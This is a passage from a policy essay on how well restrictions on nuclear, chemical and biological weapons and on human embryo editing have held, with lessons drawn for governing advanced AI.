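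That apparent success is hard to credit to the treaty because countries chose whether to join. Some signed because they had no interest in a bomb, so their restraint is not evidence that the treaty works. Others wanted one but signed reluctantly, under pressure from allies or in exchange for reactors, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then stood in their way. In still others, later leaders may have regretted signing but feared that leaving would reveal their plans. All three groups look the same in the data, and every government has a reason to claim that it belongs to the first. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes this selection problem and concludes that no statistical method may ever fully solve it.

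The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt in 2016. They estimated each country's chance of ratifying the treaty in each year from its characteristics at the time. They paired members with non-members that had similar estimated chances of ratifying, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, they estimated the annual probability of pursuit at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

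The pairing accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as rivalries with neighbours, but not for secret intentions, which governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden factors would have to be very large to reverse their result, which gives more confidence in the direction of the effect than in its size. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

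The treaty's offer of civil nuclear technology may have worked against its purpose. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors made recipients more likely to seek weapons and to get them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues nearly the opposite, because a civil programme attracts attention that makes secret weapons work more likely to be detected, and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be true if civil help makes a bomb easier to build but also easier for other countries to notice and punish.

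### How determined states got round the rules

India used a loophole in 1974 when it set off a nuclear explosion and described it as peaceful. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. India hadn't signed the NPT, so it broke no treaty promise. The supplying countries responded by agreeing on common export rules and pressing governments that had not yet ratified the NPT to do so.

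**Iraq** belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and secretly broke it. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked secretly in other buildings on the same site. The scientists enriched uranium with giant magnets, a method the Americans had abandoned as wasteful after the Second World War and then described openly. Few export officials were watching for the parts this method required.

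Outsiders learned of the programme only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The 1991 ceasefire terms gave inspectors access to the whole country, and a defector told them what to look for. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying the magnets away as Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Inspectors then dismantled the programme over several years.

The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare far more, including uranium mines and workshops that make centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples, since a few particles of dust can reveal enrichment from years earlier. The protocol closed much of the gap that Iraq had used, but it is voluntary, and although about 140 states have brought it into force, Iran has not.

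Iraq faced a second war despite better inspection. The United States invaded in 2003, largely because it believed that Iraq still had banned weapons, and its inspectors found none, as Lavoy notes. The restriction had held, but Iraq couldn't convince Washington of that. The war killed well over 100,000 Iraqis.

**A. Q. Khan**, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the early 1970s and took designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan bought many of the parts legally, because European export lists covered complete enrichment equipment better than components. Britain's customs officers had similarly let machinery out of the country in pieces. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through traders in Dubai and a workshop in Malaysia.

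Western intelligence agencies infiltrated the network, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004, received a pardon and spent five years under house arrest. After his confession, the Security Council required every country to make such trade a crime. By then the network had been selling for well over a decade, and two of its three known customers kept what they had bought.

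**North Korea** joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' laboratory analysis showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, one of the few cases in which ordinary inspection caught cheating. When the IAEA demanded access to two waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, arguing that only one day of its old notice remained to run, and tested a bomb in 2006.

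Evading the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought North Korea close to a bomb, and leaving the treaty allowed it to finish building one. Other countries have responded with 20 years of sanctions, which have made North Korea poorer but have not disarmed it. A military attack would have put Seoul at risk, because the city is within range of North Korean artillery.

**Iran** has used evasion and loopholes, and is now debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied, correctly, that its agreement required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and the IAEA pressed it to accept an earlier deadline. But Iran had also hidden uranium imports and experiments that it was required to report. The IAEA and Western governments believe it ran an organised weapons programme until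 2003, which Iran denies.

Years of sanctions led to a 2015 deal that capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% and tightened inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran later began enriching to 60%, partly in front of IAEA cameras. The NPT sets no maximum enrichment level, so Iran could get closer to being able to build a bomb without having to hide its enrichment. By June 2025 it had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough in theory for ten bombs if enriched further.

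Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The fighting has also repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. The bombing destroyed much of Iran's nuclear equipment, but the outside world no longer knows where the nuclear material is. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since the first attack and cannot verify the uranium. They also don't know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Gulf News found no verified evidence that Iran has since moved towards a bomb, but the inspectors best placed to find such evidence have no access.

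In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior official, suggested that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for naval propulsion. The NPT bans weapons but not naval reactors, so this would be another loophole. Lawmakers had already submitted a bill to leave the treaty, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By mid-November Iran had not decided to leave, and it told the IAEA that it remained committed to inspections once the threats stopped.

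### The treaty and the arsenals in 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, and they won't meet for another review until 2031. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. The five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals.

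New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries now have no treaty limiting their weapons and are not negotiating one, for the first time since the 1970s, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (October 2026). Russia offered to keep the limits temporarily, but the United States wanted China included. China has less reason to accept a cap because it has just over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

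### Which side the nuclear record favours

Barnett and colleagues are right that the rules did not stop the most determined states. Pakistan and North Korea were poor and faced heavy pressure, but built the bomb anyway. If the strong claim were true and no restriction could last, many more countries would have followed, as informed people at the time predicted. Instead, most countries with the means to build a bomb have gone without one for half a century. Ingenuity also seldom decided the outcome. The states that succeeded either never accepted the rules or abandoned them, and Iraq, the treaty member that hid its programme best, never got a bomb.

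It is less clear how much of this restraint came from the treaty. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1985 that countries had weaker incentives to build weapons than people once thought, as Lavoy recounts. Some countries also relied on American protection, and Washington used that dependence to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But the same analysts also credited the international rules, which had become a strong force because the United States and the Soviet Union ran them together. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, a US government committee judged in the 1960s that a major effort could halt or slow the spread, but doubted that other countries would abstain indefinitely if the two superpowers continued their arms race. By that reasoning, the end of New START also endangers the NPT, though no new country has built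 a bomb since 2006.

### What researchers carry over to AI

The works that Hatz reviews find more warnings than examples to follow in this history. Several cite the Baruch Plan as evidence that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI before reaching a similar understanding of what stability would mean. Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that secrecy would give a leading AI developer very little extra time to work on safety.

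The nuclear precedent applies most directly to advanced AI chips, which, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that few suppliers can make. Mauricio Baker argues that if inspectors concentrate on chips and start developing their methods early, checking an AI treaty could be no harder than the checks nuclear inspectors have already managed. Others doubt that an IAEA for AI could keep up with software that changes so quickly, or with private companies spread across many countries. AI also has no equivalent of Hiroshima, which persuaded governments almost at once that the danger was real.

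Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, point out that chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of a model's weights. Even Khan's customers had to spend years building centrifuges and enriching uranium. Physics also sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, whereas a limit on compute becomes less effective as methods improve.

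## Chemical weapons: a ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention was meant to avoid gaps like the NPT's lack of a limit on uranium enrichment. It took effect in April 1997, and its 193 members fund an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all toxic chemicals except those held for permitted purposes, whereas most bans name the things they forbid. Article II, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Such a chemical, or any ingredient for making it, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

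The treaty permits four purposes:

- peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical being poisonous
- law enforcement, including riot control

The condition about quantity matters because inspectors cannot observe intentions. A laboratory may keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but if it has ten tonnes, inspectors can reject that explanation.

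The definition also covers parts. According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a chemical and the shell that would carry it each count as a chemical weapon, even when stored separately. Shipping the parts separately, as the British exporters did with machines, would therefore not evade this ban.

### What the lists are for

Inspectors can't visit every place that holds something poisonous. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that industry produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, far too much for anyone to track. The convention therefore has an annex with three lists, called schedules, that set out what governments must declare and where inspectors go. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, and inspectors account for them down to the milligram. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more commercial uses, and the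 controls on them are looser.

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that its schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A government laboratory that invents a new poison and makes it for use as a weapon breaks the law even if the poison is on no list. The missing entry affects only detection, because nobody has a specific duty to declare the new compound and inspectors do not routinely look for it. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general criterion. That reading would turn the convention into an ordinary list of banned substances, which a competent chemist could get round.

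### The declared stockpiles

Eight countries declared that they had chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in those declared stockpiles at a plant in Kentucky, 11 years after the final deadline members had agreed. OPCW (2023) reported that its inspectors had seen a total of 72,304 tonnes destroyed since 1997.

No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal, and the two biggest owners, the United States and Russia, were rivals. But neither gave up much, because soldiers with masks and protective suits can keep fighting through a gas attack, and both countries kept their nuclear weapons. The argument that restrictions always fail concerns technologies that offer a large advantage, and by the 1990s chemical weapons no longer offered one to a major military power. Four countries (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) have never joined,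 and the declared total excludes any weapons that members hid.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. More than 1,400 people died, most of them women and children, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026); other counts are lower. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed the declared chemicals by mid-2014.

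The attacks continued. Government forces dropped chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules and which Syria could lawfully own for treating water. They also used sarin, which Syria should no longer have had.

At first, OPCW investigators could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A joint team with the United Nations could name culprits, and in October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn. The convention's members, none of which has a veto, responded in June 2018 by voting to let the OPCW name culprits itself. Its new team analysed samples and munition fragments, interviewed witnesses, and reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine in March 2017.

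The penalty under the convention came a year later, when members suspended Syria's voting rights. They had never done this to any country before, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By then the United States had twice fired missiles at Syrian military sites, the second time with Britain and France, but those governments had decided on the strikes themselves.

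Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years but could not tell what it left out. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports a senior official's statement to the Security Council that more than 100 sites may have been involved besides the 26 Syria declared. Members restored Syria's vote in July, and in August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction they had verified there since 2014. Inspectors learned how much Syria had hidden only after its government lost a war, as had happened in Iraq in 1991.

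### Salisbury and the amended schedules

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, on 4 March 2018, a nerve agent nearly killed the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. In July the same nerve agent killed Dawn Sturgess, a British woman who had no connection with them.

British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of the nerve agents that Soviet laboratories had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. None of the schedules included it. An OPCW team took its own blood samples from the Skripals and a third patient, collected samples from contaminated places, and sent them all to independent laboratories. The laboratories confirmed the British identification, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), but the team did not say who was responsible.

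That was left to Britain, which charged three men it believes to be officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia refuses to extradite them. Twenty-eight countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025). In December 2025 a British public inquiry found that President Putin had authorised the operation, and Britain imposed sanctions on the entire GRU (UK government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*). Russia denies any involvement.

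The attack already breached the convention as it stood, according to Chemistry World, and adding the Novichoks to Schedule 1 gave inspectors the right to monitor them and their ingredients. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected at first, then agreed once the other members accepted its own proposal to list some further chemicals. Members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The additions, the first in the treaty's history, took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

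Less than 11 weeks later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight over Siberia. OPCW (2020) reported that his blood and urine contained traces of a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. Nobody has shown that the poisoners chose it because it was unlisted, but if the convention had banned only listed chemicals, the amendment would already have been out of date. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, points out this built-in weakness of using lists to carry out a general ban and recommends that members reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

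Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their laboratories had found a toxin from South American frogs in samples from him (Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026)). Russia says he died of natural causes. Its representative to the OPCW also argued that toxins fall only under the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. The OPCW says they fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention as well. The distinction matters to Russia because the biological treaty has no inspectorate, and complaints under it go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

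Russia has faced few consequences within the OPCW for any of this. According to Meduza, it has lost only its seat on the executive council, in 2023, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Any member may demand an inspection of another member's territory, and the accused government must allow it, but no member has ever demanded one. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an inspection over Navalny's death would probably find nothing, since an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and been cleaned before inspectors arrived. Britain has continued to act on its own, and in July 2026 it sanctioned seven people and two research institutes, according to the UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*.

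### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, 22 years before the chemical one, and its wording is just as broad. Members may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types or amounts that protective or peaceful work cannot justify, but the treaty provides no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped write this treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that developed weapons under cover of civilian medical research. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Because the treaty allows vaccine work, the institutes had a lawful explanation for their germs and equipment, and no outsider had the right to check it.

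In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been when they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

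Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The Soviet Union was never formally penalised. Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits lapsed within a few years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research.

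The two treaties have very similar definitions, but their records differ greatly. Under the chemical convention, inspectors watched the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons, and the known breaches since then are much smaller. Under the biological convention, a member expanded its arsenal for well over a decade. Inspection probably explains part of the difference, but the chemical convention also began after the Cold War, when both superpowers wanted to disarm. A chemical arsenal is also much harder to hide than a freezer of germs that can be grown again.

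The biological weapons treaty's wording mattered even without inspectors. India could call its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful, but Soviet officials could not say the same of weaponised anthrax, so when it caused an outbreak in 1979 they had to lie and blame contaminated meat. A ban defined by purpose removes most loopholes, so a determined government has to violate it in secret, which only verification can counter.

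### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal scholars distinguish precise rules from broad standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Louis Kaplow argued in a 1992 article that the main difference is when someone decides what the law requires. Legislators settle a rule's content before anyone acts, which takes a lot of work but makes the rule easy to apply. Courts work out what a standard means afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore suit common conduct, while standards suit conduct that is rare or hard to foresee.

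A precise rule helps honest people, because a factory manager can check a list in a few minutes. But people who want to evade the rule can also see exactly where it stops. Britain's Board of Trade passed any machine with a thick enough driving screw, and developers can game limits on AI training that depend on a stated amount of compute. A standard has no exact limit for an evader to stay within. For this reason, many countries' tax laws include a standard, a general clause that lets courts cancel the savings from an arrangement whose only real purpose was to avoid tax.

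The drawback of a standard is that it needs a judge whose rulings are binding, as a tax court's are. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a country's rights or refer it to the Security Council, but only the council can impose binding measures, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The convention's broad wording therefore protects it well against chemists looking for loopholes, but poorly against Russia, which can veto those measures.

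Broad standards also have loopholes, usually in their exceptions. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and the gas killed more than 120 of the hostages. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, a purpose the convention permits. The convention's members took until December 2021 to decide, by a divided vote, that the exception does not cover spraying chemicals of that type.

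The chemical convention uses a broad standard to decide what is illegal and precise lists to decide what inspectors check, so an outdated list weakens detection but does not make anything legal. A law on AI could copy this structure, and broad wording will be more useful if AI systems become good at finding gaps in precise rules. But purpose is harder to establish for AI than for chemicals, because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, unlike a shell full of sarin, and the same training run can serve medicine and weapons research. The convention's test of quantity may work better for AI, because inspectors could check whether a developer is using far more compute than its declared purpose needs.

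## Human cloning and the editing of embryos

Barnett and colleagues admit that the ban on human cloning looks like a counterexample to their thesis. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell 30 years ago, and there is still no good evidence that anyone has cloned a human. Embryo editing is a related and more informative case, because a Chinese scientist has already broken the restriction on it and several American companies want to commercialize it.

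To clone an animal, a scientist takes an egg, replaces its nucleus with the nucleus of an adult's body cell, and places the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. The offspring has almost exactly the adult's DNA. In heritable embryo editing, a scientist takes an embryo made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and injects a tool that changes a chosen stretch of its DNA. If the embryo becomes a child, the change can be in every cell, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit it. These bans do not cover gene therapies for existing patients, such as those approved for sickle cell disease, which target only cells that play no part in reproduction.

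### A failed treaty and many national laws

Hardly any government defended cloning babies, yet governments could not agree on a treaty to ban it. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries wanted to keep legal. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

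National legislatures did more, and the British Parliament closed a loophole unusually fast. A 1990 British law required a licence for work on human embryos but defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. On 15 November 2001 a judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the law. An Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, talked of coming to Britain to clone a baby. Within three weeks of the ruling, Parliament passed an act making it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation.

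Embryo editing is now illegal in 70 countries, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). Some of these laws had no penalties until recently. Japan, for example, already prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but there was no punishment for doing so. Its parliament passed a new law in July 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026), and criminal penalties will apply from 24 July 2027 (UA.News). Laboratory research stays legal under ministers' supervision.

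The United States blocks trials of heritable embryo editing indirectly. A company may normally start testing a new treatment on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency objects. For about a decade, Congress has added a paragraph to the yearly spending law that stops the FDA from acknowledging any application involving an embryo with a heritable change. The version before Congress for the 2027 budget year treats such an application as never received, so the 30-day period never begins.

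The paragraph lapses with each budget, so its opponents only have to keep it out once. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee put it back within weeks. The House has voted to keep it for 2027, according to Seed Today's *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill*. In late September the Senate had still not agreed on overall spending levels, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *The Topline* (2026).

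Congress also denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos, but Jewish World Review points out that no federal law forbids editing them in a laboratory with private funds. Patent owners also restrict embryo editing. The Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre that licenses the most precise editing tools, told the magazine Undark that its licences prohibit using them to alter the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos), according to *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

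### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. During IVF, his team injected the embryos with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene CCR5. HIV usually needs this gene's protein to enter a cell. Twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, were born in the autumn of 2018.

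The medical case for the experiment was very weak. Clinics could already reliably keep a father's HIV from reaching the child by washing the sperm. The edits also failed to give either girl the exact mutation that naturally protects some people, and they left one girl with a working copy of the gene.

The team evaded the checks at several points. A Chinese court later found that the team had forged an ethics approval. The team had also sent other people to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from IVF treatment. The doctors who implanted the embryos did not know they had been edited. Several American scientists knew something of the plan or the pregnancy, but none made it public.

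He Jiankui's secret came out because he wanted credit for the work. He had entered the trial in a public Chinese registry and was preparing to announce the births. On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and reported it, and three days later he defended the work at a scientific summit in Hong Kong. Scientists around the world condemned it. But a private clinic with customers who wanted secrecy would register nothing, and an edited child looks like any other. People who say nobody has followed him can know only that nobody else has been caught or has announced it.

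Chinese rules at the time forbade the experiment but set no criminal penalty for it, so prosecutors charged the scientist with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. Since March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

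A third edited child was born in 2019, from a pregnancy already under way when the story broke. That year the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos too, first to protect against HIV and then to prevent inherited deafness. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and Rebrikov is not known to have implanted any edited embryos.

One breach did much less damage to the restrictions on editing embryos than to the American controls on encryption, because the births in Shenzhen didn't remove the obstacles for anyone else. Producing another edited child would still require a laboratory and a willing couple, and would still be a crime in most countries.

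### The companies and the calls for a moratorium

Four American companies have tried to turn embryo editing into a business since 2025, and two have closed. Bootstrap Bio of California ran out of money in late 2025. Its co-founder, Chase Denecke, had talked about running trials in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Manhattan Genomics of New York broke up after its founders quarrelled. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which summarised an investigation by the *Financial Times*.

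Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It says it will establish whether embryo editing is safe before it sells anything. Katherine Long, a reporter who investigated the company, told KQED radio that it was looking at other places to do the research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal.

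Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026 and says it will operate only in the United States. Its scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases and test which editing tools can correct the faulty gene. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop its ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie had a personal relationship with He Jiankui after his release, but says he has no part in the company.

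A fifth firm, Nucleus Genomics, already sells a related service, screening embryos for diseases and for traits such as eye colour and IQ. It charges $9,999 and offers the screening through more than 165 clinics. It also funds research on germline editing at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing to its customers one day.

None of these companies has reported starting a pregnancy. They mostly plan to get round the American ban lawfully, by having it repealed or by moving abroad. Denecke told the *Financial Times* that the first customers would probably be couples who travel to countries with loose IVF rules. The bioethicist Alta Charo fears this and calls it "genome-editing tourism". Seventy countries have a ban, which leaves well over 100 without one, although most of those have few laboratories able to do the work.

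Researchers have twice asked for more uniform rules. In 2019 a group that included two of the inventors of CRISPR editing proposed that countries pause all clinical use of embryo editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide for themselves. In May 2025 three organisations that represent the gene and cell therapy industry called for a ten-year worldwide ban. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group opposed to embryo editing, argues in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* that their involvement is notable because their members include major biotechnology companies. Those companies also have their own reason to worry, since a scandal over edited babies could hurt sales of their therapies. Neither proposal has become a treaty.

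The organisations estimated that it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that with enough funding "you could probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months. Both estimates could be right, since Berry was talking about implanting an edited embryo, which takes far less time than finding out whether the child and grandchildren will be healthy.

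### Why so few people have tried

Barnett and colleagues attribute the restraint over human cloning to how long its benefits take to arrive. This explains well why no government has raced to clone its best scientists, since the clones would need 20 years or more to grow up. It fits would-be parents less well, because they want a child rather than a competitive advantage, and a pregnancy takes only nine months. Owners already pay around $50,000 to clone a dead dog, and some people would surely pay more to clone a dead son or daughter.

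Another reason the payoff from embryo editing is small is that most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease need editing. According to Undark, researchers who looked at 19 single-gene disorders in 2019 estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year, compared with about 96,000 IVF births in the country. The numbers are larger elsewhere, with up to 200 couples in India for one blood disorder and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

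Berry concluded from the same facts that enhancement is the only real use of embryo editing. Demand would be enormous if editing could reliably make children more intelligent, but intelligence depends on many genes, and experts doubt that editing could change it much.

Medical risk also explains a good deal. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by the same method, they placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogates and got two live babies. At similar success rates, attempts in women would cause repeated miscarriages and probably produce some very sick children.

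CRISPR can cut in the wrong place or lose a whole chromosome, and it often edits some of an embryo's cells but not others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't be sure what the rest contain. Newer tools rewrite the DNA without cutting through both strands. In July 2026 Hunt reported two studies that used one of these tools on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wasn't involved in the studies, thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a non-starter but now thinks it might become possible. So the delay has been useful even if it ends soon, because children edited in the 2030s would face smaller risks than the twins did.

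Public revulsion is harder to establish. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. IVF met considerable hostility before the first birth in 1978 and is now routine, which suggests that such feelings can fade. Revulsion may matter more through its effect on investors. Will Harborne, a partner at the venture capital firm LongGame Ventures, told the *Financial Times* that ethical problems made the firm unwilling to fund embryo editing in the near future.

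Embryo editing requires no scarce material like enriched uranium, and one founder has estimated that it could cost only a few thousand dollars. But anyone attempting it would need the help of embryologists, doctors and an IVF clinic. Most of these people could lose their licences, though the Shenzhen case shows that someone can deceive them.

Local ethics committees don't always prevent unsafe trials either. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* describes a Shanghai hospital whose committee approved a trial on patients despite inadequate safety evidence. The authorities fired the two lead researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years, but only after journalists had reported the child's death. Such penalties deter a professor more than they deter the founder of a start-up in another jurisdiction.

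The record on embryo editing is also short. Scientists first edited human embryos in 2015, and the one known offender acted three years later. Even if his conviction deterred nobody and such breaches happened about once every 12 years on average, there would be a roughly even chance of eight years without another. The lack of known cases since 2018 is therefore weak evidence that the punishment worked. Cloning has a longer record, but it is also more dangerous and helps fewer people.

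These explanations overlap, since legislators banned the procedures partly because they were dangerous and repugnant. Later events could still show which explanation matters more. If editing proved safe in animals over several generations and governments kept their bans, revulsion would look more important than risk. A proven way to raise intelligence would test whether the bans have held because people had little to gain by breaking them, since parents and perhaps governments would then have a strong reason to do so. If a company found a country that allowed the procedure and clinics willing to perform it, but still held back, the law could hardly be the reason.

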